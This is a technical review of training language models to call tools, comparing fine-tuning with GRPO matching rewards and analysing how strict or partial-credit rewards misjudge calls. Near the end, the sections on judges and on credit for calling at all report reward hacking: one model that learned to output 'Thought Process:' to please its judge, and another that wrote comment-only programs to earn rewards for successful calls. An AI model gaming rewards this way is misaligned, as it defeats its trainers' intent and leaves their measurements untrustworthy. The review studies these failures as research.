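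The fine-tuning data included reasoning copied from a larger model, DeepSeek-R1. Qian and colleagues believe that their model picked up the surface of this reasoning, such as the phrase "but wait", without learning to reconsider anything. But Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model on DeepSeek-R1 reasoning, using 5,518 ToolACE examples, and it did well:

| Qwen2.5 7B on BFCL | Non-live calls | Live |
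|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, Qian and colleagues | 45.15 | 57.13 |
| Fine-tuning, Zhang and colleagues | 87.54 | 77.87 |
| GRPO, Qian and colleagues | 86.17 | 74.90 |
| GRPO, Zhang and colleagues | 88.23 | 78.24 |

The two teams' GRPO results are within 4 points of each other, while their fine-tuning results are 42 points apart on non-live calls. The fine-tuning runs used different data and prompts, but so did the GRPO runs. The most likely explanation is that Qian and colleagues' fine-tuning went badly, perhaps because of an unsuitable learning rate or too many passes through the data, though they don't report those settings. Their table also probably contains a copying error, since the 3- and 7-billion-parameter models fine-tuned on 400 examples have identical scores in six of seven columns.

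Zhang and colleagues' own comparison shows a much smaller benefit. These are their average BFCL scores for single-turn calls:

| Training method | Half the examples | All 5,518 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on calls only | 81.02 | 81.47 |
| Fine-tuning on reasoning and calls | 81.50 | 82.71 |
| GRPO | 83.01 | 83.24 |
| Fine-tuning on one half, then GRPO on the other | – | 83.17 |

GRPO leads fine-tuning with reasoning by only half a point, which could be noise, since GRPO's score on live items fell by 0.66 points when the amount of data doubled. It leads fine-tuning on calls alone by 1.8 points, so most of its advantage disappears once the fine-tuned model has some reasoning to copy. In the reward ablation, GRPO without the required reasoning format scored 81.94, close to fine-tuning on calls alone, even though it trained on about 70,000 examples. Reasoning therefore seems to be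 the main thing the reward added here.

They also report that a model trained with GRPO on xLAM data scored 6.4 points higher than a published model fine-tuned on xLAM. The published model has 8 billion parameters and a different base model, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from the training method.

### A stronger baseline

In September 2026, Laskar and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, using six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. They fine-tuned with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the model's original weights and trains a small set of added ones. The next table shows exact-match accuracy, averaged over the six models, when the training and test examples came from the same dataset.

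| Dataset | Untrained | Fine-tuning with LoRA | GRPO | Fine-tuning, then GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xLAM | 73.7 | 87.8 | 83.2 | 84.4 |
| ToolACE | 26.0 | 30.5 | 27.0 | 27.8 |
| Glaive | 44.1 | 46.7 | 46.3 | 44.3 |

Fine-tuning was best in 15 of the 18 comparisons. On xLAM, its lead over GRPO shrank from 6.4 points for the smallest model to 2.9 for the largest.

GRPO did worse even though it used much more computation and the same function computed its reward and scored the tests. However, the reward gave partial credit, while the reported accuracy counted only complete matches. The model also wasn't prompted to reason before the call, so the experiment may have left out the reward's main benefit.

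The choice of LoRA made a large difference. Laskar and colleagues also fine-tuned all the weights of the 4-billion-parameter model:

| Qwen3 4B | Untrained | LoRA | All weights | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xLAM | 76.6 | 88.0 | 80.4 | 83.3 |
| ToolACE | 28.1 | 30.4 | 22.8 | 25.5 |
| Glaive | 45.3 | 47.6 | 44.1 | 46.1 |

GRPO does worse than LoRA but better than full fine-tuning on all three datasets. On ToolACE and Glaive, full fine-tuning also left the model worse than it was before training, much like Qian and colleagues' result at 7 billion parameters. Neither Qian and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues say whether they used LoRA, so a weak full-parameter baseline may account for part of the gap they reported. But Laskar and colleagues tried only one full-parameter setup, and other settings might have worked better.

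Weak fine-tuning baselines are also a problem outside tool calling. According to *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026), the common view that fine-tuning memorizes while reinforcement learning generalizes comes from experiments whose conditions varied widely, some with short training or no long reasoning in the data. In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025), fine-tuning on varied prompts and worked reasoning matched or beat reinforcement learning on puzzles and arithmetic.

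### Transfer to other datasets

Laskar and colleagues also tested each model on datasets other than the one it had trained on. GRPO did better than fine-tuning in 29 of these 54 tests, with an average lead of less than one point.

But 18 of the 54 tests used models trained on a mixture of all three datasets, so those models had already seen examples from the dataset they were tested on. In the other 36, GRPO was the sole winner 25 times and fine-tuning 8 times. GRPO led fine-tuning by an average of 1.4 points and a median of 2.2. The differences in individual tests ranged from 29 points in GRPO's favor to 34 points in fine-tuning's favor.

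Most of GRPO's advantage over fine-tuning comes from reducing accuracy less. Fine-tuning lowered accuracy below that of the untrained model in 24 of the 36 tests, while GRPO did so in 6. For example, fine-tuning the 1.7-billion-parameter model on Glaive lowered its accuracy on xLAM from 68.1% to 43.5%, while GRPO on the same data raised it to 72.8%.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model separately with GRPO and fine-tuning on several tasks, including a tool-use dataset where the test compared the model's calls with reference calls. To avoid a weak baseline, they tried many settings for each method and compared the best results. The two methods reached similar accuracy on the new tasks, but the model lost more of its general abilities with fine-tuning.

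They argue that many different answers can solve a task, and GRPO reinforces those the model already tends to write. Fine-tuning pulls the model toward someone else's answers, which may be far from its own. In their experiments, the size of this shift, measured on the new task, predicted how much the model forgot.

Another experiment used science questions to test whether learning from mistakes matters. Training only on the model's own correct answers preserved its abilities about as well as GRPO did. Adding wrong answers from another model to ordinary reference data didn't help. So the benefit seems to come from using the model's own answers, not from penalizing its errors.

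This suggests that models could be trained to call tools with less compute by sampling answers from the model, keeping those whose calls match the reference, and fine-tuning on them. The model would keep its own reasoning and argument order. None of the tool-calling comparisons in this section includes this baseline.

### When GRPO made the model much worse

GRPO's worst transfer results were unexplained drops in accuracy on xLAM after training on ToolACE. Accuracy fell from 66.0% to 46.8% at 0.6 billion parameters, from 76.6% to 41.4% at 4 billion, and from 78.3% to 57.0% at 32 billion. It rose by 1.5 to 5.4 points at the other three sizes.

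The training data alone can't be the cause, because fine-tuning on ToolACE never lowered xLAM accuracy by more than 1.1 points. Model size doesn't explain it either, since some unaffected sizes fall between affected ones.

The models may have learned to stop calling tools. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, found that standard refusals in public tool-use data had this effect on a small model. Its accuracy on non-live BFCL calls fell from 88.0% to 31.4%, and filtering out the refusals brought it back to 84.8%. They fine-tuned with LoRA, so LoRA doesn't always protect a model from this. But this explanation fits GRPO poorly, since Glaive has even more no-call examples and caused no such collapse.

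Alternatively, the models may have learned to write only one call per answer. Since 54.2% of xLAM examples need parallel calls, such a model could get at most about 46% right. The two lowest GRPO scores, 41.4% and 46.8%, are close to that limit. Laskar and colleagues' reward also penalizes missing calls only lightly. This is a guess, and it doesn't explain why three of the models were unaffected. Counting the calls in the failed answers would test it.

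### Fine-tuning first, then the reward

The two methods can also be used in sequence. Dariani, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *One Policy Is Enough*, using chemistry questions that need two to six calls and a reward for matching both the tool and its arguments. The table gives F1 scores for tool names on 200 test questions.

| Model | Untrained | Fine-tuning | GRPO | Fine-tuning, then GRPO |
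|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.62 | 93.54 | 92.11 | 95.76 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.25 | 94.75 | 94.47 | 95.93 |
| Qwen3 4B | 80.21 | 93.41 | 84.45 | 95.68 |

Fine-tuning alone beat GRPO alone on all three models, and combining the two worked best. Dariani and colleagues attribute the first result to the amount of information in each example: fine-tuning uses every token of the reference, while GRPO gets one number per attempt. The models wrote reasoning before each call, unlike those in Laskar and colleagues' experiment, so a lack of reasoning can't be the only cause of GRPO's loss in the Laskar experiment.

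Fine-tuning followed by reward training seldom gave the best results for Laskar and colleagues, who used only half of the data in each stage. Dariani and colleagues used nearly all their examples in both stages. Qian and colleagues also reused their data, but at 7 billion parameters, GRPO started from a model that fine-tuning had damaged and slightly lowered its BFCL score, to 35.18%. The reward seems able to improve a fine-tuned model only if that model is already good.

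Dariani and colleagues' models also learned to correct calls after an error message. In one example, the model wrote an argument name with a space instead of an underscore, read the error and repeated the call correctly. The reference data contain only successful calls, so the model can't have copied this behavior from them. But learning it requires working tools during training, and Dariani and colleagues don't report how often it occurred.

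### What is left for the reward

For requests similar to the training data, a matching reward doesn't teach a model to call functions any better than well-tuned copying does, and it takes more compute. The 22-point gap in Qian and colleagues' experiment is probably due more to their fine-tuning than to their reward.

The best-supported benefit of a matching reward is that the model loses less of its existing ability than it does when copying the reference. This matters when users bring unfamiliar tools, but the ToolACE collapses show that the benefit isn't guaranteed. Better reasoning is a plausible second benefit, but the evidence comes from one model and differences of one to three points. Comparing GRPO and LoRA on several unfamiliar datasets, with both models reasoning before each call, would show how much of the reasoning benefit is real.

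## Correct calls that differ from the reference

Fine-tuning and matching rewards both treat the stored reference call as the only correct answer, although many requests have several correct answers. A valid alternative is a call or sequence of calls that differs from the reference but does what the user asked. The table gives an example of each kind.

| Kind | Reference | Valid alternative |
|---|---|---|
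| Equivalent value | city="New York City" | city="NYC" |
| Omitted default | unit="celsius" | unit left out |
| Harmless optional value | unit left out | unit="celsius" |
| Another order of independent calls | Paris forecast, then Palo Alto | Palo Alto forecast, then Paris |
| Another tool | get_ticket(ticket_id=1) | get_user_tickets(), whose result includes that ticket |
| Longer route | find(path="ResearchDocs", name="draft") | List the files, open ResearchDocs, then search there |
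| Clarifying question | city="Springfield, Illinois" | Ask which Springfield the user means |

The ticket and file examples come from *Forethought* (2026), a paper about a tool-calling system. The paper reviews multi-turn answers that BFCL marked wrong. In another example, a user wants to fly from Los Angeles to New York, and the reference uses the airport codes LAX and JFK without looking them up. The system looked up both codes and logged in before booking, and BFCL penalized it for these extra steps.

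Whether an alternative is valid depends on the tool. *Switchcraft* (2026), a paper about sending each tool-calling request to the cheapest suitable model, treats city="CHI" as equivalent to city="Chicago" in a sales tax lookup, but a real tax service might not recognize the abbreviation. The longer file search finds the same files but leaves the program in a different folder, so a relative path in the next call would point somewhere else.

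A clarifying question only loosely fits the definition of a correct call, since it doesn't complete the task. It belongs here because it is often the best response when the request omits information the call needs, and a reward that requires a call gives it no credit.

### How a reward could make correct calls rarer

Kulkarni, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *TIER*, object that rewards based on a reference penalize other orderings and equivalent tools. The argument can be laid out in steps:

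1. A matching reward measures similarity to one reference call.
2. Some requests have several calls that would succeed.
3. The model sometimes writes one of the others.
4. GRPO compares the answers in a group, so a lower reward can become a negative advantage.
5. Training therefore makes some successful calls rarer.

The weak point is the word "can" in step 4, because the outcome depends on the other answers in the group.

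Suppose the model writes four answers to the Paris request. Two give London as the city, one is correct but leaves out `unit`, and one is `get_weekly_forecast(city="Paris")`. If the weekly tool returns a forecast for each of the next seven days, its result includes tomorrow's, so two of the four answers serve the user. All four have the right format. The table gives their scores, with advantages in brackets, under Qian and colleagues' printed formula, the gated reward from MATCH and an all-or-nothing reward.

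| Answer | Useful? | Printed formula | Gated | All-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| city="London" | No | 1.8 (+0.67) | 0.7 (+0.87) | 0 (0) |
| city="London" | No | 1.8 (+0.67) | 0.7 (+0.87) | 0 (0) |
| unit left out | Yes | 1.4 (+0.37) | 0.4 (−0.17) | 0 (0) |
| get_weekly_forecast(city="Paris") | Yes | −1.4 (−1.72) | 0 (−1.57) | 0 (0) |

Under the printed formula, training reinforces the call with the wrong city more than the correct call that omits the unit, and it strongly suppresses the correct weekly forecast call. If the rule compares arguments only between calls to the same tool, the weekly forecast call scores −3, but the answers rank in the same order. The gated reward is worse here because it makes both useful answers less likely. The all-or-nothing reward does no harm because all four answers score 0.

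The penalty for a correct alternative also grows as the model produces the reference call more often. The call without `unit` returns the same forecast as the reference call and has an advantage of +0.37 in this group. In a group with three copies of the reference call, it would get −1.73 under all three rewards.

### Order within a step and across steps

Qian and colleagues' formula gives the same score whatever the order of calls within one answer. But when researchers split a conversation into single steps, the model has to follow the order of the stored conversation from one step to the next to match the reference.

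Suppose a user wants tomorrow's Paris weather and a list of restaurants there. The two lookups are independent, but the stored conversation happens to start with the forecast. If the model starts with search_restaurants(city="Paris"), the printed formula gives it −1.4, the same as for the weekly forecast. The model can't make up for this in the next training example, because the history there already contains the forecast. Making both calls at once would save the user time, but it earns 2.4 instead of 3, or 0 if the reward is all-or-nothing. With four independent lookups, the stored conversation contains only one of 24 possible orders.

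Ignoring order altogether would also be wrong, because some calls depend on earlier ones. For example, a file has to be copied before the copy can be renamed. *Switchcraft* uses an order-sensitive comparison for one dataset in which calls change files and messages, and an order-insensitive one for parallel calls. A finer rule would require information about which calls depend on others, which reference calls don't normally include.

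### How often strict matching rejects correct calls

The most careful measurement comes from *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026), which tests whether models ask permission before acting. Ten models used simulated tools to do short tasks, such as tidying files or editing a calendar. In 29 of the scenarios, the text gave enough information to work out every argument of the intended call. The models called the intended tool 1,011 times in those scenarios, and a rule requiring every argument to match the reference accepted 59.3% of these calls.

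Two reviewers then judged 200 calls, 100 that the strict rule had accepted and 100 that it had rejected, without knowing which were which. The sample included some calls that models made after receiving permission. Both reviewers considered all the accepted calls equivalent to the intended one. When the sample is weighted to represent all the calls, one reviewer considered 87% of the rejected calls equivalent and the other 91%. The strict rule therefore rejected about four in ten of the correct calls.

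Most of these rejections came from formatting. A matcher that standardized spacing, number formats and documented date formats accepted 89.0% of the 1,011 calls, close to the reviewers' estimates of 93.9% and 96.0%. Among the remaining calls, the reviewers disagreed about three rewritten profile biographies and three calls with redundant or conflicting calendar times. They agreed that six calls that did something narrower or safer than intended were not equivalent to the reference.

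Both reviewers came from Pochampally's lab, and the looser matcher was developed in response to the same calls used to test it. The audit also leaves out calls to other tools, so it measures differences in how models write arguments and can't estimate how often they find another tool or a longer sequence of calls that works.

*Switchcraft* reports a much larger effect on datasets that researchers use for training. It scored the same answers from GPT-5.3-chat with BFCL's checker and with a new checker that reads the tool's schema:

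| Dataset | Answers | BFCL's checker accepts | New checker accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL, single-turn | 2,351 | 84.13% | 86.73% |
| Hermes | 8,940 | 59.73% | 86.49% |
| Glaive | 83,814 | 43.99% | 88.46% |
| xLAM | 60,000 | 17.35% | 82.32% |
| ConFETTI | 506 | 0% | 53.16% |

Across all the datasets, the new checker accepted 79,446 answers that BFCL's checker rejected, and BFCL's accepted 470 that the new one rejected. Some of the answers BFCL's checker rejected differed from the reference in ways that any strict matching reward would also penalize. One omitted page=0, the default given in the tool's description, one listed two search keywords in the opposite order, and one left out the final Z in a timestamp.

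Even so, the xLAM figure is weak evidence about matching rewards, because BFCL's checker also had programming faults. It stopped with an error whenever an argument had the standard type "object", even if the call was identical to the reference. The paper doesn't separate these crashes from rejections caused by strictness. Laskar and colleagues' matcher is better evidence because it was used as a training reward. Going by their accuracy figures for xLAM, it wrongly rejected at most about 26% of the untrained models' answers and 12% of the fine-tuned models', and some of the rejected answers were surely wrong.

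### When the reference is wrong

Sometimes the reference call is wrong. *Switchcraft* corrected 71 of the 506 references (14%) in ConFETTI, a set of human-written conversations. Fourteen called the wrong function, as when a user asked what an insurance policy covered and the reference fetched general policy information. Another 21 had a wrong value for an argument. GPT-5 flagged suspicious references and a person decided on each one, but nobody reviewed the rest, so there may be more errors.

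When the reference is wrong, a reward for matching it gives full marks for repeating the mistake. Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, found the same problem in a test of customer-service agents. A user canceled two flight reservations and asked what the other upcoming flights cost. The agent added $402 and $306 and answered $708. The test failed the agent, which had done everything right, because it required the reply to contain "1628", a total that included the canceled flights.

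In their audit of 496 tasks from four tool-calling benchmarks, the official verdict differed from the expert reviewers' verdict on 92 tasks (18.5%). The rate was 20% for BFCL's fourth version. These benchmarks mostly check final states or use a model as judge, so the figures aren't error rates for rewards that match calls against a reference. They do indicate that a published reference or scoring rule is worth checking before training on it.

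ConFETTI also had 85 conversations in which the user gave a date without a year, such as "the 25th of December", but the reference call contained a specific year, such as 2023. A model that asked which year the user meant would have failed. *Switchcraft* added the year to the user's message, which makes the test fair but removes the cases where the model was right to ask.

### Do explicit requests solve the problem?

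One objection is that training requests are usually explicit enough to allow few correct calls other than the reference. If the user writes "New York City" and the reference repeats it, the model is unlikely to write "NYC".

Acikgoz and colleagues design their data this way. The model that writes the training requests earns points when each value in the reference call, apart from true/false and empty values, appears word for word in the request. They then keep only requests for which the answering model's attempts consistently agree with the reference. This removes many ambiguous examples but also some useful ones. The Paris request, for example, would lose points because the user says "tomorrow" and the reference contains 2026-12-07, even though the model has to learn to work out the date.

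In *ComplexFuncBench* (2025), a benchmark of requests that need several calls, annotators similarly keep the shortest sequence of calls as the reference and delete tool results that would leave more than one reasonable value for a later argument.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnvFactory*, complain that synthetic requests read like lists of instructions, and rewrite theirs to leave out details that the model can infer. These vaguer requests are more realistic, but they also allow more correct calls. Even explicit wording doesn't settle which of two suitable tools to call, or whether to write out a default value.

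### Is it harmful to learn only one way?

A more serious objection is that the model needs only one correct call per request. If it always writes "New York City" instead of "NYC", the user loses nothing. A consistent style might even help, since a program is less likely to fail on a format it has handled before.

Research on mathematics gives this objection some support. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) survey 58 studies of faulty automatic rewards, most of them outside tool calling, and conclude that random errors mostly slow learning down. In one study they cite, 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were correct, and training without such wrongful rejections raised accuracy from 51.82% to 54.46%. That gain is modest given how many correct answers the original checker rejected.

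A simple calculation explains why random errors are tolerable. If a checker accepts a fraction ρ⁺ of wrong answers and rejects a fraction ρ⁻ of correct ones, the average difference in reward between correct and wrong answers shrinks by the factor

$$J = 1 - \rho^{+} - \rho^{-}$$

A checker that rejects 40% of correct answers at random and never accepts a wrong one has J = 0.6. Correct answers still earn more reward on average than wrong ones, so the model learns to favor them.

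Matching errors are consistent, though. The reward rejects "NYC" every time, so the model can learn to avoid it. This is harmless for spellings, and it probably explains why models can do well despite a strict matcher. It is less clear that avoiding a different tool is harmless, because get_weekly_forecast performs a different action from get_forecast, and the model may need it someday.

If get_forecast is unavailable or returns an error, the model should try the weekly forecast, but training has repeatedly made that call less likely. This may not matter if the model learned to prefer get_forecast only when both tools work. But it could have learned more broadly that the weekly tool is wrong for questions about tomorrow. None of these studies trains a model with both tools, removes the usual one and measures whether the model switches to the other, so the size of the harm is unknown.

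The harm is clearest when the model should ask a clarifying question. If a customer has two recent orders and writes "refund my order", the reference may contain the order number that the data's author had in mind. Under Qian and colleagues' formula, a model that asks which order the customer means gets −3, while one that guesses the wrong order still earns points for the tool and argument names. A model trained on many such examples would learn to guess, and would sometimes refund the wrong order.

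### Accepting more values

The simplest fix is to store a list of accepted values for each argument. BFCL's references do this, which probably helps explain why its checker works much better on BFCL's data than on xLAM. On BFCL's single-turn items, BFCL's checker rejected only about 3% of the answers that *Switchcraft*'s checker accepted.

Listing the accepted values for each argument separately can fail when arguments depend on one another. Suppose a user wants the thermostat at 20 degrees Celsius, which is 68 degrees Fahrenheit. If the temperature list contains 20 and 68, and the unit list contains celsius and fahrenheit, the rule also accepts 68 degrees Celsius. Storing complete calls instead of separate lists avoids this.

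Defaults are easier to handle because the schema often states them. *Switchcraft*'s checker accepts a missing argument when its documented default equals the reference value. In the group of four Paris answers, this rule would raise the reward for the call that omits unit from 1.4 to 3 and its advantage from +0.37 to +1.04, well above the London calls. It wouldn't help the weekly forecast. The rule accepts a wrong call only when the documentation gives the wrong default.

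Looser text comparison is riskier. *UniToolCall* (2026), which scores models on a combined benchmark, first standardizes the call and checks for an exact match. If that fails, it accepts a ROUGE-L score of at least 0.7. ROUGE-L measures how many words two texts share in the same order. If the rule applies this score to whole calls, the London call could pass, since six of its seven names and values match the reference.

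Ni, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *STAR*, use ROUGE-L inside the training reward, because they think all-or-nothing rewards penalize valid alternatives too heavily. Strings earn their ROUGE-L score, while numbers must match exactly. With "New York City" as the reference, splitting the text into words gives these scores:

| Model's value | ROUGE-L | Right city? |
|---|---|---|
| New York | 0.80 | Yes |
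| New Jersey City | 0.67 | No |
| NYC | 0 | Yes |

The measure gives credit for shared words but none for the abbreviation. It doesn't help with defaults either, because Ni and colleagues divide the total similarity by the number of distinct argument names across the two calls. Leaving out `unit` therefore scores 2/3, the same as asking for London.

Their reward nevertheless trained a better small model than Qian and colleagues' reward did. Both models started from the same fine-tuned Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters. Theirs scored 50.41% on BFCL v3 against 47.35%, and 38.90% on ACEBench against 29.40%. The improvement on BFCL came almost entirely from synthetic items. On live items, which use real and often ambiguous requests and so should allow more alternative calls, the scores were 66.99% and 66.55%. The two rewards also treat extra calls and format errors differently, so the results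 are weak evidence that tolerating alternatives caused the gain.

### Several references and room for extra calls

Lists of values can't cover a different tool or route. For that, the data can contain several complete references, and the reward can take the best score against any of them:

$$R(P) = \max_{m} \; R(P, G^{(m)})$$

P is the model's answer, and each G⁽ᵐ⁾ is one accepted set of calls. If the Paris example also had the weekly forecast and the call without unit as references, the two useful answers in the group would score 3 and the London calls would score 1.8. The useful answers would then have an advantage of +1 and the London calls −1, so training would favor the useful answers.

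The alternatives are hard to find in advance. An annotator may think of the weekly forecast but not of a general web search. Every reference also has to be correct, since a wrong one gives full reward to a mistaken call. For sequences of calls, storing every permissible order quickly becomes impractical.

*Synthesize and Reward* (2026) accommodates longer routes by deducting points for surplus calls only once they exceed an allowance. Within that allowance, the model can make legitimate lookups without penalty, such as finding an airport code before booking, but also pointless or harmful calls, such as a second refund. The reward also gives points for covering the reference steps, but it compares only tools and argument names, not values, so a forecast for London could count as covering a reference step that gets the forecast for Paris.

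### Asking another model to judge

A language model used as a judge could in principle accept every kind of valid alternative, including a sensible question, but it also accepts wrong calls. *Switchcraft* tried a strong model as judge and gave up on it, partly because it often passed calls with subtly wrong argument values. In a tool call, these are the most serious errors, because one wrong digit can change a payment tenfold.

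Judges can be inconsistent as well. LiveMCPBench uses a model to write the marking criteria and apply them. When Vaghasiya and colleagues ran it 23 times with the same agent, the scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%. Some of this variation came from the agent, which attempted the tasks afresh each time. But in a separate comparison with expert reviewers, the benchmark's verdicts were wrong for 30.5% of tasks, the highest rate of the four benchmarks the team audited.

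Training makes the problem worse, because the model can learn to produce whatever the judge wrongly accepts. In a case that Gupta and Joshi describe, 94% of a model's outputs turned into the phrase "Thought Process:", which its judge rewarded. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) trained models on mathematics with several kinds of checker. With one fine-tuned judge, the training reward kept rising, but after about 450 steps an independent evaluation by GPT-4o diverged from it and later fell steeply. The rule-based checker didn't have this problem. A strict matcher is at least hard to fool this way, because it gives full marks only to the reference.

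A compromise is to keep the matcher and have the judge recheck only the calls the matcher rejects. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) does this for mathematics, using a rule to check each answer and a small model to recheck the rejected ones. *TinyV* (2025) adds a small model to a rule-based checker for the same purpose and reports more effective training.

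The value of appeals for tool calls would depend on how good the model already is. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge that accepted 33.6% of wrong mathematics answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. If an appeals judge had the same error rates, and a weak model's 100 calls included 30 exact matches, 10 valid alternatives and 60 wrong calls, the judge would accept about 8 of the alternatives and about 20 of the wrong calls. For the calls in Pochampally's audit, where roughly nine in ten rejections were mistakes, the same judge would restore about 31 correct calls per 100 and accept only one or two wrong ones. Appeals make most sense late in training, which is also when the matcher penalizes valid alternatives most.

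## Matching calls that accomplish nothing

Matching rewards can also make the opposite mistake to rejecting a correct call: they can reward a call that resembles the right one but does nothing to advance the task. This can happen in three ways:

- A call that fails or does the wrong thing earns partial credit.
- A call earns full credit because it fits the stored conversation, although it would be useless in the conversation the model really has.
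- The reward gives points for calling a tool at all, whatever comes of it.

### A refund to the wrong customer

Suppose a support worker asks the model to refund 60 euros to customer 4821, mark ticket 311 as resolved and email a confirmation. The reference answer contains three calls with two arguments each:

```
issue_refund(customer_id="4821", amount=60)
close_ticket(ticket_id="311", status="resolved")
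send_email(ticket_id="311", template="refund_confirmed")
```

Under the formula from Qian and colleagues, the model can earn up to 1 point for the tool names, 3 for the argument names and 6 for the values, or 10 in all. If it writes the wrong customer number, 4812, the money goes to the wrong person, but the model loses only one point and its correctness reward is 6 × 9/10 − 3 = 2.4 out of 3.

The table compares this answer with some others. The gated reward is the one from MATCH, averaged over the three reference calls.

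| Model's answer | Qian and colleagues | Gated | All-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the reference | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Refund to the wrong customer, rest right | 2.4 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Wrong email template, rest right | 2.4 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Right refund, ticket closed, no email | 1 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Right refund only | −1 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Question to confirm the customer number | −3 | 0 | 0 |

Refunding the wrong customer lowers the score no more than choosing the wrong email template, and much less than omitting the email. Suppose a group contains two answers that refund the wrong customer and two that make the right refund but send no email. Under both partial-credit rules, the wrong refunds each get an advantage of +1 and the other answers −1, so training makes the wrong refund more likely. This can happen even if the group includes a perfect answer. If the perfect answer scores 3, a wrong refund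 2.4 and the other two answers 1 each, the wrong refund still gets an advantage of +0.63.

The model would also get 2.4 for writing amount="sixty", although the refund tool would probably reject that call and send no money. A designer could withhold all the points when an argument that directs money is wrong. Someone would have to mark those arguments first, because ordinary reference calls don't identify them.

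The all-or-nothing reward avoids this problem by giving no credit when the refund is wrong, but only if all three calls are in the same training example. If the calls appear one at a time in the stored conversation, each becomes a separate example, and the model gets full credit for the two it gets right.

### Steps that work only after a correct history

Suppose the worker gives a name instead of a customer number. The stored conversation contains a lookup for Ana Silva, which returns the number 4821, followed by the refund. As in the earlier forecast and email example, the refund becomes a separate training example whose history always contains the correct lookup.

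A model can earn full reward on the refund example by copying the number from the latest tool reply. In real use, it might search for "Ana Silveira", receive 7310 and copy that number too. The refund call then follows the pattern that training rewarded but pays the wrong person, and the model has had no practice in catching its own mistakes.

Training on single steps also gives the model little practice in using tool results. It has to use stored results when a later reference call depends on them, as the refund does here, but it never receives the result of its own call. A matching reward doesn't check the model's final reply to the user. If the forecast tool returns rain and the model replies that tomorrow will be sunny, it loses no matching points because the reply contains no wrong call.

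Qian and colleagues' results only partly support this concern. The table gives percent accuracy before and after GRPO. Accuracy on Bamboogle, the web search test, is based only on the final answer.

| Model | BFCL, non-live calls | BFCL, multi-turn | Bamboogle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 16.00 → 77.96 | 0.00 → 2.25 | 20.8 → 44.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 42.52 → 81.58 | 1.00 → 3.75 | 52.0 → 60.0 |
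| Qwen2.5 7B | 66.02 → 86.17 | 4.25 → 18.12 | 69.6 → 72.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 17.44 → 74.38 | 0.00 → 1.37 | 34.4 → 52.0 |

Accuracy on multi-turn tasks stayed very low, even for models that had become good at single calls, partly because errors compound. A model that gets each step right 82% of the time and can't recover from mistakes completes a chain of five independent steps only 37% of the time. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model scored far below that, but multi-turn tasks are harder in other ways too, so the table doesn't show how much never practicing recovery lowered its score.

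The Bamboogle gains are counterevidence. The models got better at answering questions with a search tool that returned real results, even though they had trained only on stored histories. But they averaged between 0.9 and 1.6 searches per question after training, so there were few chances for one mistake to spoil the next step.

### SpaceTools: matching without running the tools

*SpaceTools* (Chen, Uy and colleagues, 2025) compared matching on stored steps with training in which the tools actually run. The model, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 that takes images as input, had tools for tasks such as pointing at an object, outlining it and estimating its depth. It had to answer questions about where things are and how they are positioned.

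For the matching baseline, they collected solutions from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and split them into single steps. They scored each call against Claude's using Zhang and colleagues' all-or-nothing reward, without running any tools. When the next step was a final answer, they rewarded the model for the answer's accuracy, so the baseline didn't reward matching alone.

In their full method, they first fine-tuned the model on 8,000 worked examples. Claude wrote 6,000 of these, and the other 2,000 came from a specialist, a copy of the same base model trained by reinforcement learning with a working pointing tool. They then trained the model with GRPO while all the vision tools ran, and rewarded only the final answer.

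The table shows their results on two spatial reasoning benchmarks and a test of estimating an object's pose (its position and orientation). All scores are out of 100.

| Training | RoboSpatial | RefSpatial | Pose | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 70.00 | 53.07 | 34.37 | 52.48 |
| Full method, no final GRPO stage | 67.71 | 51.98 | 33.28 | 50.99 |
| Full method, no examples from the specialist | 61.14 | 29.60 | 34.29 | 41.68 |
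| Fine-tuning on Claude's examples only | 59.71 | 24.91 | 32.94 | 39.19 |
| Matching baseline | 55.14 | 28.16 | 30.89 | 38.06 |
| GRPO with all tools running, no worked examples | 52.86 | 3.25 | 3.26 | 19.79 |

The full method beat the matching baseline by 14.4 points, and Chen and colleagues conclude that interactive training is key to learning complex sequences of tools. But the lead shrinks to 3.6 points without the specialist's examples, which the baseline didn't have. Even that smaller lead may not come from interactive training alone, because this version of the method was fine-tuned on Claude's examples before GRPO, and the description of the baseline mentions no such stage.

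The specialist learned from a working tool, so interaction did matter, but its benefit came mostly through the examples the specialist produced. The final GRPO stage added only 1.5 points with those examples and 2.5 without them.

Some of the baseline's deficit could come from rejecting useful calls, the fault discussed in the previous section, rather than from rewarding useless ones. The pointing tools take the object's name as free text, and another tool takes Python code, so exact matching would reject many calls that point at the right object or run an equivalent program.

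Chen and colleagues report that their model learned to switch to another pointing tool when a detection was uncertain, and to use its own estimate when a tool failed. A model trained with single-step matching could learn to recover this way only if Claude's solutions happened to include the same kind of recovery.

The last row shows the risk of dropping references altogether. With all the tools running but no worked examples, GRPO did far worse than the matching baseline. Chen and colleagues blame the huge number of possible tool sequences, which makes it hard for the model to find ones that work.

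### Credit for calling at all

Rewarding a model merely for using a tool can teach it to make calls that do nothing. *CodeDance* (2025) describes a model that answers questions about images by writing and running Python code. When the reward reinforced every successful tool call, the model sometimes wrote programs that contained only comments. Such a program does nothing, so it never produces an error, and it earned the reward for a successful call.

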